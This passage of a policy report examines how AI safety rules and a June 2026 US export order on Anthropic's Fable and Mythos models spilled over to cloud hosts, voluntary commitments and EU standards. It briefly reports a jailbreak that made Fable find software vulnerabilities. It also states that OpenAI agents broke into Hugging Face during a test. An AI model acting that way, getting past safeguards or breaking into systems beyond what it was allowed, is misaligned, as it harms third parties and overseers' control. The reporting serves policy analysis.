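It is harder to say how much of this comes from law, because the documents are consistent with both legal pressure and Google's self-interest. Anthropic explained the 30-day rule as a way to find and fix "jailbreaks", techniques for getting around a model's safeguards. A practice like this can become legally binding under SB 53 once a large developer writes it into its safety framework. But Google could also want the addendum for its own protection, since it would not want its cloud used to hack a hospital, for example.

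### The June 2026 order on Fable and Mythos

Three days after Fable's release, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. In it, Lutnick required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to Fable or to Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.

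The US government's directive reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Amazon's notice to its customers shows that the order reached Amazon through Anthropic, which "has asked us to revoke access" for all users in all regions. IsDown, a service that tracks outages, reproduces the notice in *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) with a time stamp of 1:26 a.m. on 13 June but no time zone. If that is Universal Time, Amazon posted the notice at 9:26 p.m. on 12 June in Washington, about four hours after the letter arrived. This fits the 12 June date on Reuters' brief about the notice, *Anthropic Has Asked Us To Revoke Access To Claude Fable 5*.

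GitHub also suspended Fable on 12 June. It is less clear when Google withdrew the model, because Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) record its arrival on 9 June but not its withdrawal. Amazon and GitHub kept selling Anthropic's other models throughout.

The hosts had little reason to resist. They lost only two products, which had been on sale for three days, and US export law penalises companies that knowingly help others violate it. The usual arrangement between host and developer also made compliance easy. On Microsoft's Foundry platform, for example, Claude runs in Microsoft's data centres, but Anthropic is responsible for processing the data and for the service guarantee (Virtualization Review, 2026). The host carries out the developer's decision on whether the model is available.

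Know-your-customer checks would have helped only a little, because they don't reveal the nationality of each employee who types a prompt. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) notes that the restriction could also reach foreign staff indirectly, through internal tools and automated agents that send requests to the model. It advised companies to find every system that called Fable and consider rerouting it. If Anthropic had blocked only foreigners, an American bank with one Canadian programmer would have had to do this.

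Before the order, Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had passed the information to officials, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). Amazon is both a part-owner and a rival of Anthropic, so it had reasons both to report the flaw and to keep quiet about it.

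The flaw may have been minor. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the one working exploit in Amazon's report. The result deserves some caution because Anthropic ran the test itself and had lost its newest products over the claim. But the test included other developers' models, and outsiders could repeat it. The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick's letter cited a broader risk, that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models.

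#### How the order ended

On 26 June Commerce let a list of trusted American organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. Four days later it lifted the controls on both models. The controls had lasted 18 days, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic reopened Fable on 1 July, and the hosts again followed quickly. A user test in Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) found the model working on Amazon's cloud that day. GitHub announced its return the same evening, in a post that TraeAI (2026) reproduces.

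Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The company says the classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. The cloud hosts' customers got the stricter classifier along with the model.

Anthropic also began writing a shared scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Under the proposal, each jailbreak would be scored on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily someone could discover it. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score low on the first measure, since weaker models could do the same. If the three clouds adopt the scale, it will probably last longer than anything else they took from the order.

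#### A doubtful use of export law

The order's legal basis was weak for a familiar reason. The letter treated access to a model as needing an export licence, contrary to Commerce's 2009 advice on remote access and to two later opinions, from 2011 and 2014, that Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) lists. It went further than the November rule on rented chips, which at least involved a chip that someone had shipped, whereas a foreigner who uses Fable receives only its answers.

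Mayer Brown adds that Commerce had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. An American customer with staff in Canada sued, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its powers. Commerce withdrew the requirement within three weeks, which avoided an early test of that argument but left cloud providers unsure whether the department would make the same claim about another model.

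This is an unusually strong case of spillover by the four checks. The hosts acted within hours of the order, Amazon named the request that caused it to act, and the withdrawal covered exactly the two models in Lutnick's letter. No other cause is plausible, because cloud providers do not normally stop selling a new product after three days. The order used trade law, but unlike the chip controls, it responded to what a particular model could do once someone got past its safeguards. The laws on frontier developers share that concern. The effect on the hosts was narrow, because they only had to remove two models and later restore them, not change how they guard weights or check customers.

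### The Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic

The hosts had behaved differently three months earlier, when the government put Anthropic on a national security blacklist after it refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labeled the company a "supply chain risk" (Zafar, 2026, *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*). Congress created that label to keep products that an adversary might sabotage out of military systems.

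During a dispute over military contracts, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth first announced on 27 February 2026 that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell cloud services to the Pentagon, so the announcement, taken literally, would have made them drop Claude. Amazon and Google would also have had to stop supplying the computing power Anthropic uses to train Claude, and losing these suppliers could have forced Anthropic to close.

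The formal designation followed in early March. Anthropic read it as much narrower, barring contractors from using Claude in their work for the Defense Department but not in other work. Microsoft's lawyers reached the same conclusion, and the company kept offering Claude to every customer except the department. Google and Amazon soon took the same position.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two statutes. On 26 March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked one designation, finding that the government had probably punished the company for its public criticism. On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the other while it considered the case, so Anthropic remained excluded from defence contracts.

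Bradford's idea of divisibility explains the difference between March and June better than fear of the government does, since the hosts had more to lose in March, when their own military contracts were at stake. A cloud can easily separate its defence work from the rest, as the large ones already run separate data centres for secret government work, so the March designation affected only the defence business. The June order concerned only foreigners on paper, but it cut off everyone because a cloud couldn't separate Fable's foreign users from its American ones by that evening.

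The designation is also weaker evidence about how safety rules spread, because it was a condition on military purchases and punished a developer for limiting the use of its model.

### Hosts' terms after the Hugging Face break-in

During a test in July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. There is no public sign that any cloud provider responded by demanding new promises from developers, such as to warn the provider before running such tests on its machines, though this was an obvious time to do so.

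Some terms changed in the weeks after the break-in, but the timing alone doesn't show that the break-in caused the changes. In August OpenAI announced a way to monitor its most powerful models for misuse without keeping customers' prompts, and Anthropic announced a similar change on 1 September. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* attributes Anthropic's change to complaints from business customers, who had begun to object in June. Google's addendum is also weak evidence that the break-in had an effect, because the release notes show that Google had already brought its documentation into line with the addendum by 2 June, six weeks before the break-in. The addendum's list of models now includes GPT Astra, which OpenAI released later, but Google would probably have added such a powerful model anyway.

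Clouds may have tightened their private contracts with OpenAI. Nobody outside the companies could tell.

### A host that can say no

The dispute over Fable's 30-day rule shows that a developer can get a cloud provider to sell its model on terms the provider won't accept for its own staff. Microsoft temporarily barred its employees from using the model, according to Windows Central's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees*. If Anthropic's safety systems flagged a prompt, staff at Anthropic, a rival company, might read Microsoft's data during an investigation. Microsoft was selling the model to GitHub's customers on the same terms at the time.

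Anthropic gave way in less than three months. Under the replacement, called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, customers store the data in cloud infrastructure they control. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* credits more than 100 customers and the three large clouds with helping to design it, so the pressure came from many companies, not only Microsoft. The Stack reports that customers can choose where the data is stored and how long to keep it, but Anthropic's systems will still monitor it for misuse, which is presumably what Anthropic cared about most.

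Developers would find it harder to get cloud providers to improve physical security. Amazon's cloud business has revenue of more than $100 billion a year, and renting out the computing power for a 10^26 FLOP training run would add less than 0.2% to it. Amazon might well refuse to rebuild part of a data centre or admit a customer's inspectors for so little extra revenue. Anthropic and OpenAI now spend far more than the cost of one such run, which gives them more influence, but they also need scarce chips that other customers would readily take. A neocloud that depends on a few tenants is less able to refuse their demands, much as it has to accept Nvidia's conditions of sale.

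Flow-down is thus likely to work best on small hosts, although the large clouds store many of the most valuable weights. It is also hard for outsiders to check, because SB 53 makes a developer publish its framework but not its contracts, and lets it redact passages to protect trade secrets or security. If a cloud refused to run background checks on the technicians who handle a developer's servers, neither company would have to disclose the refusal, and the published framework might stay the same.

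## Voluntary commitments signed by cloud and chip companies

Contracts between developers and cloud providers are mostly secret, but several cloud and chip companies have made public safety promises. In 2023 and 2024, governments persuaded Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia and others to sign commitments designed for companies that build frontier models. Nearly all of these promises concern the signatories' own models, not the chips they sell or the computing power they rent out.

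### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight commitments at the request of the Biden White House. They promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, protect unreleased weights and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to mark AI-generated sound and images, report what their models can and can't do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change. The commitments were to last until regulations on the same issues came into force.

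Eight more companies signed on 12 September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The eight included Nvidia and IBM, as well as software companies such as Adobe and Salesforce. Apple signed in July 2024.

The White House changed the scope of the commitments between the two rounds (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*). The July text covered only models more powerful than the best in the industry, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. Nvidia's language models were much weaker than those, so the July text would have committed it to almost nothing. The September text covered any model more powerful than the signatory's own previous best, so each new top model from Nvidia counted, even if it was much weaker than GPT-4.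 The change adapted the commitments to companies with weaker models but added nothing about chips.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

On 21 May 2024, at the AI summit in Seoul, Britain and South Korea announced that 16 companies had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The companies promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. According to the UK government, they also promised that, in extreme cases, they would not develop or deploy a model if they couldn't sufficiently reduce its risks. Four more companies, including Nvidia, joined later. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more companies signed on 7 February 2025, days before the Paris summit.

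Eight of the 20 signatories also have a large business in cloud computing or chips:

| Company | Business as a supplier | White House commitments | Seoul commitments | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Cloud, Trainium chips | July 2023 | May 2024 | Yes |
| Google | Cloud, TPU chips | July 2023 | May 2024 | Yes, from Google DeepMind |
| Microsoft | Cloud | July 2023 | May 2024 | Yes |
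| IBM | Cloud | September 2023 | May 2024 | Only a summary of existing practices |
| Nvidia | AI chips | September 2023 | Joined later | Yes |
| G42 | Data centres and cloud in the United Arab Emirates | No | May 2024 | Yes |
| Naver | Cloud in South Korea | No | May 2024 | Yes |
| Samsung | Memory chips, chip manufacturing | No | May 2024 | Only for AI that runs on its devices |

The last column comes from *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. METR counts twelve companies as having published a framework. Nvidia published its framework late, since an earlier copy of the list shows it as a signatory without one. Six signatories, including France's Mistral and China's Zhipu, have not published a framework, but none of the six is mainly a cloud or chip company.

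### What the frameworks promise

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the 12 frameworks on nine elements, such as thresholds for dangerous abilities and conditions for stopping development. The frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and G42 have all nine. Amazon's has eight, because it doesn't promise to halt development. Nvidia's has five. The table summarises the frameworks in METR's comparison, except that Microsoft's entry follows the company's newer *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026).

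| Company | Main risks | Thresholds | When it would stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (version 2.2) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; automated AI research; cyberattacks under study | Named abilities, each tied to a level of safeguards | Pauses training until the required security is in place; withdraws a model it can't make safe |
| OpenAI (version 2) | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | "High" and "Critical" | No release at High without sufficient safeguards; halts development at Critical until it has specified adequate ones |
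| Google DeepMind (version 3) | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research, misalignment | "Critical Capability Levels" | Goes ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable |
| Amazon | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research | "Critical Capability Thresholds" | Doesn't release the model until it has adequate safeguards |
| Microsoft | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, autonomy, loss of control, manipulation | Low, medium, high, critical | Pauses development and release if it can't reduce the risk enough |
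| Nvidia | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, large-scale discrimination | None for specific abilities | Can pause development "when necessary" |
| G42 | Biological weapons, cyberattacks | Abilities matched to four levels of safeguards | Restricts release, or pauses development if security is too weak |

Some of these documents set similar thresholds for biological weapons. Anthropic's applies if a model can significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use such a weapon. Amazon's applies if a model would let a non-expert do so reliably, and G42's applies if a model would enable someone with only introductory biology to do so. A test on novices could therefore serve all three companies, although Amazon's threshold is probably harder to reach because it includes the word "reliably".

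G42 also relies on other companies' test results. If one of its models does worse on relevant public tests than an outside model already shown to be below the danger threshold, G42 presumes its own model is below the threshold too. This saves a smaller developer a lot of work, but the accuracy of the presumption depends on how well someone else tested the outside model.

The stopping conditions differ more. Amazon could continue training a model it considered too dangerous to release, and someone could steal the weights in the meantime. Nvidia doesn't specify what would make a pause necessary, so an outsider could hardly ever show that it had broken its promise. Google DeepMind can accept less security than it recommends if other models with similar abilities are no better protected.

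The developers' promises have also changed. Anthropic released a third version of its policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company had dropped its earlier pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Microsoft's promise to pause is now stricter on paper than that of Anthropic, which published the first such framework.

### Do any clauses cover chips or cloud services?

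The closest thing to a commitment by Nvidia as a supplier is a clause in its framework about NeMo Customizer, software that customers use to retrain models. Nvidia says it will restrict the use of this software to retrain frontier models without safeguards, because retraining can remove a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests. The clause doesn't cover Nvidia's chips, so a customer who has a model's weights can still retrain it on them with other software.

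Amazon's framework describes the security of its cloud, including isolated networks, encrypted storage and servers designed to keep even their operators from reading customers' data. Anthropic also benefits from much of this equipment when it rents from Amazon. However, Amazon promises to add safeguards only when one of its own models crosses a threshold, so the framework would not require it to do anything if Anthropic's Claude crossed the same threshold on Amazon's servers.

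Microsoft says it can protect its models at every layer because it runs the infrastructure on which it trains and deploys them. Its framework applies to other companies' models only if Microsoft retrains them with more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If Microsoft doesn't know the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24. At the prices and chip speeds assumed earlier, that much computing costs about $4.6 million. Selling Claude through Foundry doesn't by itself trigger the framework's tests.

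None of the framework clauses METR quotes requires a company to check who is renting enough chips for a frontier training run, or to refuse to supply a developer that has no framework of its own. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework requires Anthropic to document how its models will meet its security and deployment standards even in a partner's environment. Anthropic needs information from Amazon or Google to do this, so the clause could affect a cloud provider more than the provider's own framework does.

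Microsoft may be addressing its role as a supplier through its internal rules. It says in its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* that it has reworked them to apply consistently to the models, platforms and applications it develops and deploys. SecurityBrief Asia reports that the new rules distinguish between Microsoft's roles, including that of platform provider. Microsoft lists rapid regulatory change among five trends behind its recent work, along with faster adoption of AI and more misuse. Laws on developers may therefore be one of several influences on its cloud business.

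### How well the companies kept their White House promises

Wang and colleagues turned the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company limits access to its weights to the staff who need it. They looked for answers in what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored all 480 company-question pairs, agreed on 76% of them, and settled the rest with their co-authors. The companies scored 53% on average.

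*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, with partial credit for vague promises. The median score was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

| Company | White House commitments, Wang and colleagues | Of which: protecting weights | Safety framework, Stelling and colleagues |
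|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 67% | 33% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 67% | 34% |
| Google | 77% | 33% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 67% | 18% |
| Amazon | 67% | 33% | 18% |
| IBM | 53% | 0% | No framework |
| Nvidia | 50% | 0% | 16% |
| G42 | Did not sign | Did not sign | 24% |

The percentages in the two studies aren't comparable because the studies used different standards. A company could earn a full point from Wang and colleagues with fairly basic evidence, and companies without image or audio models got full credit for marking AI-generated images and sound. Stelling and colleagues used a standard that they call aspirational. Microsoft's framework has all nine of METR's elements but still scored 18%, because naming an element earns little credit if the details are missing.

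Nvidia scored zero for protecting weights because the researchers found no public evidence that it did so, though its weights may still have been protected. Companies have good reasons to keep security measures secret, but Microsoft published enough to earn two of the three points. The paper gives two averages for this commitment, 17% and 23%, because Palantir has no points in the text and full marks in the tables. Either way, this commitment had the weakest results, and it is also the one that depends most on cloud providers.

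Wang and colleagues attribute part of the problem to companies with very different businesses signing essentially the same text. As a result, some companies that hardly develop models promised to protect model weights. Wang and colleagues recommend writing separate commitments for each role in the supply chain. The White House did something similar in 2024, when it gave Meta and Microsoft different duties in a set of commitments against sexual images made without consent. Compute providers could commit to checking large customers or to offering a stated level of security for stored weights.

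G42's third place among the frameworks calls for some caution because Stelling and her co-authors did the study at SaferAI, a research group that helped G42 write its framework. They disclose this and publish their reasons for every score, so others can check whether they were too generous. Alternatively, G42 may have scored well because a company that gets help from people who grade frameworks will naturally include what they look for.

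#### Changes since the scoring

Both studies are somewhat out of date for the suppliers. Wang and colleagues stopped collecting evidence in December 2024, before Amazon, Microsoft, G42 or Nvidia had published a framework. According to Amazon's framework, only members of approved groups with hardware security keys can reach its model data. That would probably earn Amazon the point it missed for limiting access, raising its total from 20 to 21 out of 30.

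Microsoft has changed its framework more. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) tracked the risks of CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and advanced autonomy. The 2026 version adds loss of control and harmful manipulation, so it now separately lists all four risks that the EU's Code of Practice requires every signatory to assess. It also has a new section on finding unknown risks, which might improve Microsoft's score of 7% for identifying risks, the joint lowest in the study.

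Under the new framework, Microsoft also runs the first round of tests on any model covered by the frontier rules of the EU, California or New York. Its rule on retraining uses the same one-third threshold that European guidance uses to decide when a company that modifies a model takes on a provider's duties. This is good evidence that laws on developers changed a cloud company's policy, but the change applies to Microsoft's work as a developer rather than its cloud business.

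OpenAI similarly published a separate document in May 2026 that maps its practices to California's SB 53 and the EU Code, according to AESOP Academy (2026). Large developers in California now face penalties of up to $1 million each time they violate their own frameworks. Amazon and Nvidia would face the same penalty if they trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, so their voluntary promises could become enforceable without their signing anything new.

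### Why cloud and chip companies signed

#### Imitation of leading developers

The suppliers adopted safety frameworks after the developers did. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. A year later, *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) counted four companies that had one, and Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia and G42 were not among them.

Microsoft's framework is the best evidence of copying. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, rated models as low, medium, high or critical risk, both before and after safeguards, and allowed release only at medium or below. Microsoft's framework of February 2025 used the same four ratings, two rounds of scoring and release limit. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and cloud provider at the time, so it had ample opportunity to learn from OpenAI's framework.

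Companies also shared practices through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, the month of the Seoul summit. The forum's six members had the six highest scores on the White House commitments, averaging 74%, compared with 41% for the other companies. Nvidia was not a member when Wang and colleagues scored it, and its framework resembles the others least. But the members also build the most capable models, so the forum may not have caused the difference.

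Copying explains the wording of the frameworks better than it explains the decision to sign. Some similarity would have appeared even if no company had read a rival's text, because the Seoul commitments listed what a framework should contain. A supplier that published a framework without a government asking for one would be stronger evidence of copying. Magic, a small developer of coding models, had a policy before it joined the Seoul commitments. Google DeepMind published its framework four days before the commitments, but Google is also a leading AI developer. None of the other cloud and chip companies that signed had a framework before Seoul.

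#### They build models too

Every supplier in the table of signatories develops its own AI models. Nvidia has Nemotron, IBM has Granite, and G42 has helped to build Arabic language models. Oracle and CoreWeave rent out AI chips on a large scale but don't train frontier models, and they signed neither the White House nor the Seoul commitments. TSMC and ASML also signed neither.

Apple's timing supports the same explanation. Apple had designed its own chips for well over a decade, yet signed the White House commitments only in July 2024, after announcing Apple Intelligence, its package of AI features. If designing chips had been enough, Apple could have signed with Nvidia the year before.

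Building its own models seems to have made a company a candidate to sign the Seoul commitments, but not every company that built models signed. Alibaba runs one of China's largest clouds and trains some of the country's best models, but Stelling and colleagues note that it had neither signed the commitments nor published a framework. AMD, Nvidia's main rival in AI chips, has released small language models and also did not sign.

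#### Pressure from governments

Governments largely determined the timing. The eight companies in the second White House round signed on the same day, at a meeting with Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and the president's chief of staff. Michigan Public's *These tech giants are at the White House today* (2023) describes the pledges as a "bridge" to government action. The White House was preparing an executive order, and executives of large AI developers were due at a closed Senate meeting the next day, so a company that refused to sign would have drawn attention at a bad time.

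Microsoft says its framework stems from the Seoul commitments, and it dated the first version February 2025, the month of the deadline. Amazon and G42 also published theirs that month. President Trump had revoked Biden's executive order in January, so pressure from Washington can't fully explain why the two American companies, Microsoft and Amazon, met the deadline. The summit's hosts, the companies' reputations and the new European rules may all have contributed.

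Nvidia and G42 had a further reason to please the US government. Raimondo's Commerce Department controlled exports of Nvidia's chips, and G42 needed American chips for its data centres. But there is no evidence that either company got anything in return for signing, and the department tightened its restrictions on Nvidia's exports five weeks after the White House meeting.

Signatories were under limited pressure to publish frameworks. Eight of the 20 companies that signed the Seoul commitments have published either nothing or something that METR doesn't count as a framework for severe risks, and none has faced a visible penalty. One of the eight, the Technology Innovation Institute, has no such framework even though it belongs to the government of Abu Dhabi.

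These explanations are fairly consistent with each other. Companies became candidates because they built models, governments got them to sign on particular dates, and the leading developers supplied much of the wording. The account is weakest on why suppliers without models did not sign, since neither government has published a list of the companies it approached. If officials asked CoreWeave or Oracle to sign and they refused, that would suggest that suppliers accept such promises only for their own models. If nobody asked them, their absence shows only that governments saw AI safety as the developers' responsibility.

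## How laws on developers set work for standards bodies

Companies' safety frameworks differ partly because each company writes its own. A technical standard would give companies a common text, and the lawmakers behind several laws on AI developers assumed that such standards existed or soon would. California and New York require large developers to refer to standards in their frameworks, and the EU's AI Act gives a legal advantage to companies that follow officially recognised ones. These laws create work for standards bodies, the mostly private organisations in which companies, engineers and public-interest groups agree on technical rules. European standards bodies were so late with their standards that the EU postponed part of the act.

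### Why a law leaves details to a standard

The AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to record events automatically while they run. An engineer building such a system also needs details such as which events to record and how to keep anyone from altering the record. Few legislators have the expertise to specify these details in the law, and doing so would require them to amend it whenever the technology changed.

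Since 1985, the EU has limited much of its product safety law to "essential requirements" and left the technical details to European standards. The European Commission described this system in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The people who write a standard therefore have a lot of influence over what the law requires in practice. For example, the AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which could be cheap or expensive to reach depending on how a standard defines "appropriate".

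### From the Commission's request to a legal presumption

EU law uses the term "harmonised standard" for a European standard that the Commission has requested. It takes five steps to give one legal force:

1. **Request.** The Commission asks one or more of three recognised bodies, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, to write standards for particular articles of a law. For the AI Act it asked CEN and CENELEC in 2023, before the act had passed, and sent them a revised request in 2025.

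2. **Drafting.** A joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, called JTC 21, writes the drafts. Experts join it through their national standards bodies. Seven Commission officials have registered as observers, who advise on the law but don't vote or draft.

3. **Enquiry and vote.** The national bodies put the draft out for public comment and then vote on the final text.

4. **Review.** The Commission checks whether the standard covers the legal requirements and is clear enough to apply.

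5. **Citation.** If the Commission is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

Citation creates a "presumption of conformity": a company that follows the cited standard counts as complying with the articles the standard covers. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that public authorities must then prove otherwise. For example, if a company that sells hiring software followed a cited standard on quality controls, a regulator that doubts those controls has to show what is wrong with them. The presumption applies only to the articles that standard covers, so the regulator could still demand evidence about the software's training data.

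The EU's highest court treats cited standards as part of EU law. In a 2016 case about building materials, it ruled that the Commission must monitor the drafting in detail and check the result. In 2024 it ruled that the public has a right to see harmonised standards that have legal effect. The Commission maintains that drafts and committee minutes can still stay confidential, because a draft has no legal effect until it is cited.

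One item on the Commission's checklist is that requirements should concern the design and properties of a product, not the competence or resources of the company that makes it. This could be a problem for a standard on frontier models, because the laws on frontier developers mostly regulate what a company does, such as how it guards model weights and when it reports an incident. It probably doesn't rule out such a standard, since the first AI standard that the Commission cited is about a company's procedures.

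### One finished standard, and several late ones

The Commission's request covers ten areas: risk management, data quality, logging, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and the procedure for assessing compliance. CEN and CENELEC finished the quality management standard first. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it on 30 July. The standard explains how providers of AI systems should set up and maintain the quality management system that Article 17 of the act requires. The Commission cited the standard about eleven weeks later, and it became applicable on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN/CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

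EN 18286 appears to be the only AI Act standard with a presumption of conformity by early December 2026. At least two others were still drafts in the summer. The Slovenian standards body issued CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* (2026), on logging, and CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026), on cybersecurity, as drafts dated 1 July. ("prEN" marks a draft European standard.)

This work is well behind schedule. The first request set a deadline of April 2025. When the Commission reviewed every draft that February, about a dozen officials found problems with the drafts' level of technical detail, structure and scope, and with how the standards fitted together. In October 2025 the two bodies' technical boards adopted what they called an exceptional package of measures to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development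 of Standards* (2025), a small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts.

The boards also cut the number of stages before publication. The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned that this could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. Their worry is reasonable, since much of a standard's authority comes from competitors, regulators and consumer groups all having had a chance to object. But a slow process is also a problem if companies have to obey the law without a standard.

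The remaining standards should arrive just in time for the postponed law, on a rough estimate. The public enquiry on EN 18286 opened at the end of October 2025, about nine months before the standard's publication. At the same pace, the drafts of July 2026 would become standards in about April 2027, and the Commission could cite them that summer, about five months before the first high-risk duties apply. The drafts on risk management or data quality may take longer if the drafters disagree more.

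EN 18286 is the best-documented case of AI law affecting a standards body, but it has little to do with the law on frontier models. It easily passes the four checks for a spillover, since the Commission's request cited the AI Act and the relevant article, JTC 21 wrote the standard afterwards, and its title refers to the act. However, the standard came from the act's rules on high-risk systems, which apply even to a ten-person company that sells hiring software. Those rules cover a frontier developer only if it also provides a high-risk system.

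### How the delay changed the law

The late standards in turn changed the AI Act. In July 2026 the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that amends the act and simplifies parts of it. The preamble of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) says that the late standards and the slow creation of national authorities had made compliance a heavier burden than expected. The Omnibus sets new starting dates for the high-risk rules:

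| High-risk systems | Original start | New start | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems used in listed areas, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| AI in products that already have safety laws, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

Under the Commission's original proposal, from November 2025, the duties would have begun a set number of months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other help were available, with the two new dates as the latest possible start. A private committee's progress could therefore have determined when a law took effect. The final text has only fixed dates, so companies can plan for them, and only the legislators can postpone the law again, even if JTC 21 misses another deadline.

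The preamble is unusually direct evidence that work in a standards committee affected legislation. The postponement might have happened anyway, because national authorities were also late and many companies wanted a delay for reasons unrelated to the standards.

Article 41 of the act lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself if the standards bodies fail to deliver. In February 2026 the Commission said it had no plans to do so, although it might issue guidance to fill the gaps. It valued the agreement among industry and other groups that a standard represents. It also has far fewer experts available than the standards committee. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) counted around 200 people registered for the committee's November 2025 meeting.

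The Omnibus also creates more work for the standards bodies. Companies that must comply with both the AI Act and another product law, such as the one on medical devices, complained of doing similar paperwork twice. The preamble tells the Commission to request standards that combine the two sets of rules. The combined standards should build on the cited AI standards, most of which don't exist yet.

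### A code first for general-purpose models

The postponement did not affect the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025. Article 40 allows harmonised standards for these models as well as for high-risk systems (European Union, *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*), but the Commission decided to try its Code of Practice first. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in November for MLex, a regulatory news service, that standards would follow only after feedback from using the Code, which could leave companies without legal certainty until at least 2030.

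In a May 2026 copy of its FAQ, the Commission still describes all the standards in preparation as being for high-risk systems. There is no public sign that it has requested any for general-purpose models since.

*An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, a guide by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risks, describes the Code as a bridge until such standards exist. The Commission and the member states' AI Board have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to show compliance. According to the Omnibus preamble, however, a code has limited legal effect and gives no presumption of conformity. OpenAI can use the Code to explain to the AI Office how it meets its duties, but it keeps the burden of proof, which would shift to the AI Office under a cited standard.

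"Without legal certainty" therefore seems too strong for a developer that has signed the Code and follows it. That developer knows fairly well what the AI Office will look for, though it has less protection if it and the Office disagree. A developer that hasn't signed has neither that knowledge nor that protection.

There is also a good argument for waiting. EN 18286 took about three years from the first request to citation, even though it covers quality management, with which industry has decades of experience. GPT-4 was the leading model when the Commission sent that request. A standard for testing frontier models that took as long could be out of date by the time it was cited. The Code can change faster because it doesn't need a vote by every national standards body.

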